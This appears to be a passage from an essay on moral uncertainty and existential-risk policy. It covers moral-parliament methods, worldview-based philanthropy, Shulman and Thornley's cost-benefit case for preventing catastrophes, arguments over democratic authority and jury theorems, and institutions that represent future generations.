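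Delegates could also divide the money. With a budget of $100 million and projects that can be built at any size, the shelter would get $20 million and the others $40 million each. On each view, this split would be worth between 24% and 43% as much as spending the whole budget on that view's best project. The division only works if the projects can be scaled down, since a shelter that is only one-fifth built may protect nobody.

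| Method | What the funder chooses |
|---|---|
| Most credible view | Vaccine or standards |
| Expected choice-worthiness | Shelter |
| Normalised by best and worst option | Standards, narrowly |
| Normalised by spread | Vaccine, narrowly |
| Ranked-choice voting | Standards |
| Approval voting, two approvals each | Vaccine |
| Divided budget | 20% shelter, 40% vaccine, 40% standards |

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built a public tool for such comparisons, introduced in *Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool* (Shiller, 2024). Users choose worldviews, give them seats in an imagined parliament and pick a method for reaching a decision. Each worldview has weights for different kinds of beneficiary, present and future people, preventing harm versus creating good, types of value, and risk. The tool combines these weights with the features of 19 hypothetical projects, including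 scale, which is how much good a project would do if it succeeded and all its effects mattered.

Rethink Priorities used the tool to model the effective altruism movement. It gave two thirds of the seats to forms of utilitarianism, because 67% of respondents to the movement's 2019 survey had called themselves utilitarians. The parliament considered nine projects in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk. Following the most credible view sent the money to catastrophic risks. Maximising expected choice-worthiness divided it between AI and shrimp welfare, while ranked-choice voting directed it towards shrimp welfare. Approval voting spread the money across causes. Bargaining and letting each worldview spend its own share spread it most widely.

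The projects are invented, and Rethink Priorities chose their scales partly to give intuitive rankings, so the results compare methods rather than real charities. Empirical guesses mattered as much as moral ones. In a test that gave every worldview equal seats, multiplying the scale of a fund that campaigns for safety laws by ten made it a favourite under expected choice-worthiness and bargaining, but not under approval voting. Rethink Priorities also warns that a theory about what is permissible may not fit a tool that scores everything by value. The seats represent one movement, and a parliament based on the survey of philosophers would have far fewer utilitarians.

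### Dividing a real budget

Coefficient Giving is the best-known funder to divide its money by worldview. A worldview in this sense includes beliefs about evidence and strategy as well as moral values. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, published in November 2025, names four:

- global health and wellbeing, which favours measurable gains, often for very poor people
- global catastrophic risk
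- scientific and technological progress
- an animal-inclusive worldview

Coefficient Giving considers an objection to dividing money among causes. Investors diversify partly to avoid ruin, but a philanthropist who wants to do the most good faces no equivalent of bankruptcy and might do better to give everything to the best cause. Coefficient Giving's main reply is that there may be no common scale for identifying the best cause. It calls this position controversial and accepts that it will not maximise impact by any single standard.

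Dividing the money can make sense even when moral views can be compared on a common scale. The best projects in each area are limited, so the hundredth grant for pandemic research may do less good than the first for animal welfare. A funder with staff in several areas can also move money faster if its beliefs change. Both reasons are weaker for someone giving $100 a year.

Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* adds an argument from fairness. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, compares itself to one of a group of friends who buy lottery tickets and agree to split any winnings. People with different values, not knowing who would become rich, might have made a similar agreement. Open Philanthropy had already argued in its original statement on worldviews that people behind such a veil of ignorance would probably agree to some diversification.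 The argument also raises the question of who was in the group, since the four worldviews leave out many people's values, including most of the African, Confucian and Thomist reasons for protecting the future.

A fixed split can miss exceptional opportunities. Karnofsky imagines that $1 spent on reforms for caged hens does as much good as improving five years of human life, while $500 spent on the best health charities improves one year. Then a rare-disease treatment appears that would improve two years of life per dollar. It is a thousand times better than the usual health grant but less than half as good as the hen reforms. A funder using one scale would always reject it. Karnofsky favors deals between worldviews so that unusually good opportunities get funded, even if that means funding fewer of another worldview's ordinary ones.

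In 2018 Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least 50% of its available capital for long-termist work and about 10% for straightforward charity, mostly on the advice of the charity evaluator GiveWell. It expected the funders of Good Ventures to make the final decision. Recent spending is much larger. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025 and increased its grants for technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million. Its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports over $400 million in grants to help people and farm animals. GiveWell says that Coefficient Giving has set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, about a sixth of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025.

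These figures do not show how much each worldview received. Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula for balancing worldviews, and its CEO admits in a letter that some budget decisions between them are still zero-sum. Outsiders can't check whether a division follows from a funder's credences if those credences are not public. A funder could fix this by publishing each worldview's share and the reasons for changing it.

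### Acting on what the views share

Weighing the views is sometimes unnecessary, because some projects do well on all of them. The original shelter is a poor candidate because it does little for people alive today. But the version that cuts the risk seven times as much beats the vaccine on both the total and the narrow view.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that many real projects are of this kind. They think governments should use the cost-benefit analysis that already guides decisions about road safety and pollution. In their view, this analysis justifies far more spending to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

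Their risk estimates come mostly from Ord's 2020 book and a related interview. Over the next hundred years, Ord gave a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 17%, or 1.85% a decade if the risk stays constant. Since such a disaster would kill at least five in nine people, an average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one in the next decade, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

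They propose better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war, and research on AI safety. The items they list cost about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume the package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage point.

1. A 0.1-point cut in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
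2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. The lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses for saving a life is $7 million. At that value, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefits arrive after ten years and the government discounts them at 7% a year, they are worth $646 billion today.

The $7 million is the value of a statistical life. For example, this would be the value if 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their risk of death by one in 10,000. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, a benefit of $517 billion, so the package passes the test even if only the benefit to them is counted.

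These assumptions are financially cautious. With a 0.5-point cut in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits would be over 20 times the cost.

Shulman and Thornley expect such a policy to reduce existential risk almost as much as one based on strong longtermism, because the best measures would be funded either way and later ones would achieve less. For example, if safer research and early detection would each halve a 1% risk from engineered pathogens, the first to be adopted would remove half a percentage point and the second only a quarter. The two policies would still prioritize some risks differently. Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at only 0.1%, far below his 5% estimate for the war itself, so preventing nuclear war is a higher priority when the aim is to save people now alive.

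### How far to trust the calculation

The newest risk estimates Shulman and Thornley cite come from Metaculus, a forecasting website. In 2025 its users put the chance of a thermonuclear war before 2070 at 11%. Their answers also imply a 7.6% chance that an engineered pathogen kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Either event could kill far fewer than 5 billion people.

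The AI estimates are the most out of date. Ord assumed a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120, while a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2059. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, that date had moved to 2047, while the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction stayed at 5%. In early 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote that new models were reaching benchmarks much faster than most forecasters had predicted. If Ord's 10% risk from AI fell entirely within the next 20 years, it would be about 5% a decade instead of 1%. Shulman and Thornley's figure for spending on the problem, less than $100 million a year, is also out of date, because Coefficient Giving alone now spends more than that.

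The size of the risk affects the calculation only indirectly, however. The $646 billion depends on the assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points, and the package would break even at about 0.06. Shulman and Thornley support their assumption by imagining a large set of worlds that might be ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes their judgement clear but is not evidence for it. If the risk is 1.85% a decade, the package would need to remove about a twentieth of it, which seems possible, but if the risk is 0.1%, the package would have to remove all of it. Their 2024 working paper lists Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, which funds work of the kind they recommend, so an independent estimate would be valuable.

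Their case for preventing pandemics is firmer. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. This argument relies on a disaster that has happened. About 94% of the listed spending is for pandemics, and only $10 billion is for AI, which Ord estimates to be the largest risk.

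Ord objects that a package can pass the test on average while parts of it fail. If the better half of the spending achieved nine tenths of the reduction, the other $200 billion would bring benefits of only about $65 billion, and a careful government would not fund it. Ord also notes that Britain has a fifth as many people as the United States and values a statistical life at about £2 million, so the same package would fail there by a wide margin. Thornley replies that much of the package would pass under less cautious assumptions, and that smaller countries could share the cost. But countries struggle to reach such agreements even when all of them would gain.

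Cost-benefit analysis itself involves moral choices. It adds up tiny reductions in risk across millions of people, which is impermissible under Curran's argument about Arthur when others face near-certain death. At a discount rate of 7%, a life saved a century from now counts for less than one eight-hundredth of a life saved today. The result also depends on the dollar value placed on a life. American medical researchers often treat $50,000 as the most a health programme should cost for each healthy year it adds. Shulman and Thornley think that figure is outdated and calculate that at $100,000 a year the package would be worth about $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At $50,000, the package as a whole would fail the cost-benefit test, though they believe many of its parts would still pass.

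The calculation also leaves out foreigners. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk would save at least 5 million people worldwide in expectation, fewer than 4% of them Americans. Shulman and Thornley say there is a case for counting the rest, as the Biden administration did when it estimated the harm from carbon dioxide. Including them lowers the package's cost per life saved from $2.2 million to $80,000. But bednets save a life for about $4,000, so a funder who values everyone alive equally should prefer them for as long as there are people who need them. The argument therefore supports more spending on catastrophes by the American government, but a global charity would need a different argument to fund the package.

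Shulman and Thornley want to replace the longtermist argument, which they say "overshoots" by demanding extreme sacrifices from the living for minuscule reductions in risk. Ord's broadest objection is that concern about extinction extends well beyond this argument. For example, a person may feel part of a partnership between generations and not want ours to be the one that ends it. This gives them a reason to spend more than cost-benefit analysis recommends, but no reason to accept ruinous sacrifices. Even someone who values all generations equally may think there are limits to what a government can demand. In *The Precipice*, Ord himself suggested that the world might eventually spend 1% of its income on existential risks.

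Ord is right that longtermists can consistently stop short of extreme sacrifice. Thornley agrees that some longtermist arguments do not demand too much, but replies that these arguments give officials no rule for deciding how much risk a programme must remove for each billion dollars it costs. Cost-benefit analysis supplies such a rule, even if its inputs are uncertain.

### Paying for more than self-interest

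Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify little spending on a refuge meant mainly to let a few survivors rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley call such projects pure longtermist goods and would fund them according to citizens' altruistic willingness to pay, meaning what people would give up to honour their moral commitments. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

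There are precedents for counting what people would pay to help others. The US Department of Justice, for example, has counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. One objection is that altruists care about the costs to other people as well as the benefits, so the two should cancel out. Shulman and Thornley answer that future people will not have to pay for our refuges. They also respond to the suggestion that charities should do the work instead, arguing that many people will contribute only if they know others are contributing too.

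Under the rule, Shulman and Thornley say, longtermists should persuade citizens to care more about the distant future, and then accept whatever level of spending those citizens support. Their moral reason is respect for other people's preferences, and their practical reason is that the public may shut longtermists out altogether if it fears they would raise taxes and cut pensions for tiny reductions in risk. Ord thinks politicians may also lead opinion, as some did in ending slavery. Thornley accepts that kind of advocacy and objects only to governments imposing burdens far beyond what people are willing to bear.

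Under this rule, the value of future lives affects the budget only as far as living people care about it. The funder's shelter would receive the same money whether humanity could expect 10^14 descendants or 10^24, unless citizens would pay more because of the larger number. A total utilitarian will think this gives future people far too little, but someone who holds the narrow view will think it reasonable, since the money is spent as living people wish.

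Finding out what citizens would pay is difficult. Shulman and Thornley are encouraged by experiments in which a reminder of the long term changed many people's judgement of extinction, but those participants did not have to give up any money. In the seven-country survey, support for future generations fell when the policy was a climate tax. An average can also hide a lack of support. If 1% of Americans would pay $500 a year for refuges and everybody else would pay nothing, the average is $5, but a $5 tax on everyone would make 99% of the country pay for something it doesn't want.

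## Deciding whether the public should have authority

Letting citizens' willingness to pay set a budget gives the public some influence, but officials and experts still decide what to ask and how to spend the money. Cremer and Kemp want the public to have real authority. They argue that deliberative assemblies should consider policies to reduce existential risk, which would then need approval from a wider pool of ordinary citizens. They take their idea of democracy from the political theorist Hélène Landemore. In her view, a large and varied group of people with equal power deliberate and then combine their preferences, for example by majority vote.

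### The arguments for public authority

Cremer and Kemp give three reasons why the public should have authority over existential-risk priorities. Avoiding extinction and shaping the long-term future are common projects of humanity, so anyone who wants to exclude some people's views needs a compelling argument. Diverse groups judge better than groups of similar experts. And voters restrain extreme measures, because they are unlikely to tolerate risks that could kill a large share of them.

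The appeal to a common project doesn't settle whether the public should have authority, because a shared interest in a decision isn't enough to make it everyone's to take. Humanity's future also depends on which theories physicists pursue and how many children people have, yet few of us think the public should vote on either.

One explanation is consent. Cremer and Kemp point out that ordinary citizens will bear the risks of these policies. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably help. By the same reasoning, a laboratory's sincere belief that its research will save lives overall is not enough to justify exposing a city to a one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic.

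Nobody could get individual consent from eight billion people, however, and if each person had a veto, nobody could drive a car or build a chemical plant. Inaction can also expose people to danger without their agreement. So people have to consent to a procedure rather than to each risk. In an interview with IAI, a website about philosophy and ideas, the former British Supreme Court judge Jonathan Sumption says that the legitimacy of coercive measures depends on agreed mechanisms of consent. People can accept a way of making decisions even if they profoundly disagree with a particular decision. A national election is one such mechanism, but if American voters approved a technology that endangered everyone, they would be accepting the risk on behalf of the other 96% of humanity.

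Consent mainly supports a power to refuse. It is a reason not to expose people to a danger against their will, but it doesn't show that they would choose the best way to prevent one. To show that the public should direct the work, Cremer and Kemp need their claim that involving the public leads to better judgement.

### Whether crowds judge better

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the first jury theorem goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. It concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose three people vote independently, and each has a 55% chance of being right. All three are right 16.6% of the time and exactly two are right 40.8% of the time, so the majority is right about 57% of the time, and larger groups do much better.

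| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 55% of the time | If each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The last column shows that if each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, adding more voters makes the group almost certain to be wrong.

Independence matters just as much. Suppose a million voters would each be right 55% of the time, but each has a 10% chance of copying the same commentator instead. When the commentator is wrong, each voter's chance of being right falls to 0.9 × 55%, or 49.5%. The majority will then almost certainly be wrong too, so it is no more reliable than the commentator.

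Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that competence and independence are in fundamental tension. For example, giving every voter the same expert briefing may make each better informed but also expose them all to the same error. Dietrich (2008) had already argued that no single interpretation of probability justifies assuming both.

Cremer and Kemp rely more on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. Romaniega (2023) illustrates it with a small example in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*. The example has four plans for stopping a pandemic, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points, and three analysts who try to improve whichever plan they receive.

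- Dina turns the 25-point plan into the 50-point plan and the 75-point plan into the 100-point plan, but she can't improve the 50-point plan.
- Emil can only turn the 50-point plan into the 75-point plan.
- Farah can only turn the 25-point plan into the 50-point plan.

If each plan is equally likely to be the starting point, Dina averages 75 points and the others 68.75. A team of Dina's clones would still average 75, because they would all get stuck in the same place. But if the three analysts take turns, they always reach 100. Hong and Page prove more generally that, under their conditions, a large enough group drawn at random from a huge pool beats an equally large group of the pool's best performers, because the best performers are all copies of one person.

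Romaniega counts ten assumptions behind this result. They include that everyone scores every plan in the same way, that no two plans tie, and that nobody ever makes a plan worse. Whenever a plan falls short of the best one, somebody in the pool must also be able to improve it. Under these assumptions, the random group always reaches the best answer unanimously, which is a reason to doubt that they describe real committees. Romaniega also proves a similar theorem without clones, using assumptions he considers more realistic, in which ability beats diversity.

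The mathematician Abigail Thompson had criticised the theorem earlier, and other scholars replied in its defence. Romaniega does not deny that diversity can help. A team of virologists who have all overlooked the same problem would gain from a colleague who can see it. But real experts are not identical, so the theorem doesn't support Cremer and Kemp's broader claim that gains from diversity outweigh gains from individual accuracy.

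The assumption about scoring fails when people disagree about values, and neither theorem resolves such disagreements. For example, a total utilitarian would consider replacing the vaccine with the shelter an improvement, while someone who holds the narrow person-affecting view would consider it a step backwards.

Even on factual questions, people may not be competent enough about the far future for either theorem to apply. Schmidt and Barrett ask whether this favours government by experts. They suggest that experts may be hardly better than anyone else at such questions, in which case we might have to rely on diverse crowds. That would weaken the experts' claim to rule, but the jury theorem wouldn't support the crowd's claim either. If everyone has a 50% chance of being right, a majority vote of a million people is no better than a coin toss. If a common misconception lowers each person's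 chance to 45%, the vote is worse than a coin toss.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib argue that voters don't need to recognise the best policy in advance if they can tell that things are going badly and remove the government. They think this defence of democracy holds even though crowds may lose their advantage in judgement as technology makes individual predictions more accurate. The power to remove a government is a good reason to keep a surveillance programme or an expensive shelter under democratic control. It gives much less protection against extinction, because nobody would be left to vote.

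### Whether voters restrain governments

Cremer and Kemp say the historical record supports their claim about restraint, because democracies prevent famines, although not malnutrition, and make war less likely. The exception for malnutrition suggests a limit to this restraint. A famine is sudden and visible, so voters can punish the government that allowed it. They have less to react to when harm is slow, or when a government neglects a danger that has not yet caused harm.

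The evidence on war is also hard to interpret. Schmidt and Barrett note that the claim about peace applies especially to relations between democracies. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, point out that many scholars credit democracies' peace and prosperity to liberal institutions in general rather than to elections. Voters also sometimes support war, as most Americans did when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003.

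Cremer and Kemp cite surveys showing little public support for using nuclear weapons. People may answer differently when a survey describes a particular war. In an experiment published in 2017 by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, most Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. This result gives little reason to expect the public to oppose extreme measures, particularly when the victims are foreigners.

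Elections did not stop the United States from giving its president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons either. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up a telephone and "in twenty-five minutes seventy million people will be dead". Cremer and Kemp add that fear of nuclear war led to unprecedented military secrecy, with little evidence that it helped stop the weapons from spreading. They could fairly reply that these cases show what happens when governments take decisions away from the public. But a democracy took those decisions away, so a country needs specific checks on emergency powers as well as elections.

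Voters can also be too cautious. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge complaints that the public is far too averse to genetically modified crops and nuclear power. If a public veto on nuclear power kept a country burning coal, it would avoid the risks of nuclear power but increase those from coal.

Comparisons of whole countries favour democracy more clearly. Schmidt and Barrett know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-term goals, and it found a strong positive correlation with democracy. Democracies also tend to be richer, which may explain part of the link.

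### The case against guaranteed democracy

Porter and Gibbons argue that democracy has three weaknesses in dealing with existential risk. One vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to study policy. For the same reason, holding comfortable false beliefs does them little harm, and they may lose friends by abandoning those beliefs. Politicians who want to be re-elected prefer benefits that voters will notice soon, and they can leave the burdens to later generations. Many existential risks are unlikely, remote or highly technical, which makes all three problems worse.

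Remoteness is a stronger objection for asteroids than for AI or engineered pandemics, which could kill today's voters. The objection that success is invisible applies to all three. A government that prevents a pandemic may get no credit, because voters never see the disaster.

Leaders in other systems have short-term incentives too. Goldstein and Salib use a political science theory that starts from the number of supporters a leader needs to stay in power. A dictator who depends on 1,000 people can split $1 billion into payments of $1 million each. A president who needs 40 million voters could give each only $25, so it makes more sense to spend the money on roads, schools or disease monitoring that benefit everyone. This gives democracies an advantage in supplying public goods, if voters notice them.

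Philosophers who value democracy for its own sake, for instance because it treats people as equals, usually allow exceptions. Schmidt and Barrett report John Halstead's argument that nearly all major theories of democracy are committed to "high-stakes instrumentalism". On this view, very high moral stakes outweigh democracy's intrinsic value, and we should then use whichever procedure gives better results. Many democrats accept that courts may stop a majority from persecuting a minority. Kapelner, who defends democracy's non-instrumental value, also grants that emergencies may outweigh it.

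Few stakes are higher than extinction, so Halstead's argument makes the public's claim to authority depend on results rather than rights. It favours experts if they would avoid a disaster that voters would cause, and voters if the reverse is true.

Porter and Gibbons reach a related conclusion from Rawls's theory of justice, which guarantees citizens an equal vote. They start from his rule that the people choosing the principles of justice must pick ones they would want earlier generations to have followed.

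1. No generation would want its predecessors to have exposed it to extinction or permanent tyranny, which would make its other rights worthless.
2. The parties know democracy's weaknesses, so they have reason to doubt that it always minimises existential risk.
3. They therefore have reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice.

The parties would have reason to prefer what Porter and Gibbons call political experimentalism, which lets societies try some non-democratic systems as long as these protect people's other basic rights. One such system might give more power to well-informed citizens, and another might choose legislators by lottery. Porter and Gibbons compare the parties to a man who must bet on several horse races without time to inspect the horses. He sees that one horse has three legs in casts. The others could be even worse off, but he has reason to doubt that this one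 will win every race.

Porter and Gibbons conclude that existential risk gives the parties a significant, though not necessarily decisive, reason to drop the guarantee. They do not claim to know which system is safest, and they set aside Rawls's argument that equal political rights support citizens' self-respect.

Even so, the argument is too broad. No system *always* minimises existential risk, so the same doubt could count against almost any guaranteed right. Porter and Gibbons accept that the parties may have reason to reject other liberties if those also get in the way of minimising the risk. Experimenting with the vote is riskier than betting on a horse, because people who lose the vote can't use it to end the experiment. The results would also be hard to judge because, as Porter and Gibbons note, nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe to find out which system handles it best.

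*Democracy*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, makes the fair point that democracy's defenders should compare it with untried systems as well as existing dictatorships. But people who imagine an autocracy that would do better usually leave out the corruption, flattery and succession fights that have troubled most real autocracies.

### Permanent emergencies and permanent values

Some theorists would keep democracy for normal times and suspend parts of it in emergencies. Schmidt and Barrett discuss Ross Mittiga's argument that emergency powers can be legitimate when the stakes are high enough, as many people thought during the COVID-19 pandemic. Mittiga also argues that climate change may be an ongoing emergency. A longtermist could extend this argument to every existential risk. Schmidt and Barrett answer that few theorists think a state can become legitimate just by doing enough good.

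They also warn longtermists to be wary of any government that effectively declares a perpetual emergency. Sumption describes Britain in the Second World War as a temporary dictatorship, and thinks it remained safe because the danger was extreme and the measures were temporary. But the danger of an engineered pandemic will last for as long as people know how to make the pathogen. Sumption also asks who decides what counts as an emergency. He says that if people disagree after abandoning their normal way of settling disagreements, they can only settle the matter by force.

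Emergency powers could also let one group impose its values permanently. Goldstein and Salib argue that this would require a dominant institution with no serious military or economic rival, and that no such institution has ever existed. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights make it harder for such an institution to form. If future technology allows bad policies or rulers to last much longer, the power to remove them becomes more valuable.

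This is a strong reason to support democracy, especially for longtermists, because a permanent mistake would be worse on their view than on almost any other. The argument has two limits. Goldstein and Salib's reassurance about dominant institutions depends on powerful AI emerging in liberal democracies, but it could also emerge elsewhere. A majority can also try to make its own values permanent, so courts and minority rights matter as much as voting.

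### How much authority each kind of decision needs

The case for public authority is strongest when a decision imposes a danger or burden on people who might refuse it. The argument that the public has better judgement is weaker. Research, private giving, company decisions and state coercion therefore call for different amounts of public control.

Research usually needs the least public authority. A vote can't settle how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and majority control could suppress unpopular work, including criticism of longtermism. Cremer and Kemp want researchers from more varied backgrounds, less hierarchical institutions and fewer conflicts of interest. Universities and institutes can make these changes without giving the public a veto over their conclusions. But scientists should need public permission to run experiments that could start a pandemic, because those experiments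 endanger people outside the laboratory.

Private donors mostly offer help that people are free to decline, so they too can have wide discretion. Democratic control of their money would also tend to miss neglected causes, because donors who had to follow the majority's priorities would mostly fund what governments and other donors already fund. In the 1950s, when many American states still restricted contraception, the heiress Katharine McCormick paid for most of the research behind the contraceptive pill. A public vote might well have rejected the project. Bold funders also expect many of their grants to fail, and such grants are hard to defend one at a time before an assembly.

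This objection supports having many independent funders more than it supports the freedom of any one of them. If one or two foundations supply most of a field's money, whatever they overlook goes unfunded. A comment on the forum post *High stakes instrumentalism and billionaire philanthropy* suggests a compromise in which the law reserves a fund for a cause, such as global health, and the public decides how to spend it within that cause. A fund for preventing catastrophes could work the same way, which would prevent voters from moving its money to more popular causes.

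Donors need closer scrutiny when they try to influence governments. Cremer and Kemp point to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that has passed advice from prominent existential-risk scholars to the British government. Such advice can be useful, but officials should know who paid for it and hear from people who reject its premises.

A company that builds a dangerous technology imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. Even a 0.1% chance of killing everyone means eight million expected deaths. Shareholders and customers can accept that risk for themselves but not for their neighbours, so the company's own safety policy is not enough. An elected legislature should decide how much risk is acceptable and give a regulator the power to stop projects that exceed that limit. Voters can leave the engineering judgments to specialists, as they already do for medicines and aircraft,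 where specialists work under laws that a legislature can change.

States need the clearest authority, because they can tax, search and imprison people who object. Measures such as compulsory surveillance or a ban on a technology should have a basis in law and be open to court review. In a fast-moving crisis, a government may have to act before there is time for debate. For example, a legislature could allow officials in advance to close laboratories for 90 days, and require a new vote to extend the closure.

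## Representing people who are not yet born

An elected legislature can accept a risk on behalf of its voters, but many of the people who would live with the results do not exist yet. Political theorists treat this as part of the boundary problem, the question of who is entitled to take part in a democratic decision (the *demos*). A vote can't settle that question. Gosseries (2021), in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, points out that we can't find out whether children should vote by asking them to vote on it. Letting only adults decide would assume the answer.

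### Who belongs to the demos

Theorists mostly choose between two principles for deciding who should have a say in a decision. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests the decision affects. The all-subjected principle includes only those whom the decision binds, usually because a state will enforce it against them. When Belgium decides whether to keep old nuclear reactors running near its border, it affects people in the Netherlands whom Belgian law does not bind. They have a claim to a say under the all-affected principle but not under the all-subjected one.

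Both principles seem to include future people. Nuclear waste will affect people thousands of years from now, and most laws have no expiry date. Lawrence and Reder (2025) use the all-affected principle to argue that international bodies should have proxies, living people who speak for future ones.

Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, denies that we can affect people several generations away. The non-identity problem explains why someone might think this, since policies that change who is born leave no distant person better or worse off. Tännsjö still thinks we have to make moral decisions about the future, but he denies that democracy requires us to involve future people in making them.

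The political theorist Ludvig Beckman makes a similar argument about the all-subjected principle. A law applies only while the government in power upholds it, so "only the future can enforce the law on the future," as he writes in a passage Gosseries quotes. Future people can repeal our laws, and if they keep them, presumably they want to.

Gosseries tests this argument by comparing periods of time with territories. France can punish a citizen for a crime committed abroad once that person comes home, and a state can seize a house whose owner lives elsewhere. But nobody from 2150 can travel back to stand trial under our laws, and today's police can't travel forward to make an arrest. Gosseries takes ruling to mean both making rules and enforcing them, so he concludes that we leave rules to distant generations without ruling them. Old rules can still be hard to escape. A country that repudiates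 a century-old debt will face angry creditors, but the creditors who enforce the debt are alive today.

### When nobody can repeal the decision

Beckman's reply works well for a tax code, which a later parliament can rewrite. It is much less reassuring for actions that later people can't undo. A government can keep people off an island by banning entry or by destroying the island. Only the ban counts as ruling, though destruction keeps people out more effectively. Gosseries asks why democratic legitimacy should matter when we regulate the colour of future ice creams but not when we decide whether humanity will exist.

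After extinction, nobody would be left to repeal any laws. This shows that ruling people is not the only thing that calls for justification. It does not refute Beckman, because a generation that caused extinction would still not be ruling its descendants.

The all-affected principle has trouble with extinction too. If a gamble with a dangerous technology ends humanity, the people who would have lived never exist, so on a narrow person-affecting view the gamble harms none of them. If humanity survives, the gamble has not harmed them either. A broader version of the principle could include everyone a decision might affect, but the living would then be a negligible minority of those entitled to a say.

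Gosseries's reason for thinking that no generation can rule the distant future would not hold under permanent lock-in. Forethought's paper on lasting changes short of catastrophe describes artificial agents that could enforce a constitution indefinitely, so today's rulers could have theirs enforced after they die. Under the all-subjected principle, future people would then be entitled to a say in that constitution.

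Gosseries concludes that effects as large as extinction and lock-in would call for including future people in democratic decisions if that were possible, but it is not. The living can still decide by a fair democratic procedure, and they have duties of justice and morality towards those who come later. In *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power*, Beckman (2023) also denies that democratic legitimacy always requires including future generations.

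An official whose job is to represent future people is a living person with opinions about what those people will need. No unborn person has authorised that official to speak. The best argument for such an office is that it helps living people make fairer and better-informed decisions.

### Offices, committees, assemblies and courts

Governments have tried several ways to represent future generations, and philosophers have proposed others. *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (John and MacAskill, 2021) recommends government research institutes with archivists, reports on how proposed laws would affect people not yet born, citizens' assemblies charged with protecting the future, and a legislative house for future generations.

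| Design | Who chooses the members | Main powers | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner (Wales, since 2016) | The Welsh Government | Advises and reviews public bodies | More attention to the long term, but slow and uneven change |
| Ombudsman (Hungary, from 2008) | Parliament | Investigated complaints, joined court cases and called for a halt to environmental damage | Lost its independence after about four years |
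| Parliamentary committee (Finland, since 1993) | Parliament, from its own members | Reports on long-term questions | Has lasted three decades, though its effect on laws is hard to trace |
| Futures assembly with later rewards | A lottery | Mostly advice | Untried |
| Constitutional court (Germany) | The two chambers of parliament | Can overturn laws | Led to stricter climate targets in 2021 |

Hungary's ombudsman had more power than the Welsh commissioner or the Finnish committee and lasted the shortest time. When the country adopted a new constitution, parliament merged the office into a general human rights commission and left a deputy with weaker powers. Finland's Committee for the Future consists of 17 members of parliament. Once each term, the government writes a report on the future, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. The committee may have survived partly because it threatens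 nobody.

Tyler John, in *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, cites research that found too much formal power to be a major reason why governments abolish such bodies. But Congress stopped funding the US Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 even though it had no formal powers. John reports that 91% of congressional staff in a 1990 study found the office's reports useful or very useful. According to one analysis, its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion.

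Courts can protect future people by enforcing the rights of those already alive. The German Constitutional Court's 2021 climate decision relied on the freedom that living complainants would have after 2030. Parliament soon raised its 2030 target for emissions cuts from 55% to 65%. A child born this year will be 74 in 2100, so this approach can address harms that are decades away. It can protect people in 2300 only if their interests happen to match those of someone alive today.

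### An assembly rewarded by its successors

John wants to give representatives a financial reason to care about later generations. Between 100 and 600 citizens, chosen by lottery, would serve a single term of three to five years. They would spend about a year learning from experts, then commission research and advise the government. About 30 years later, another assembly would judge how well they had served future people and set their pension bonuses accordingly.

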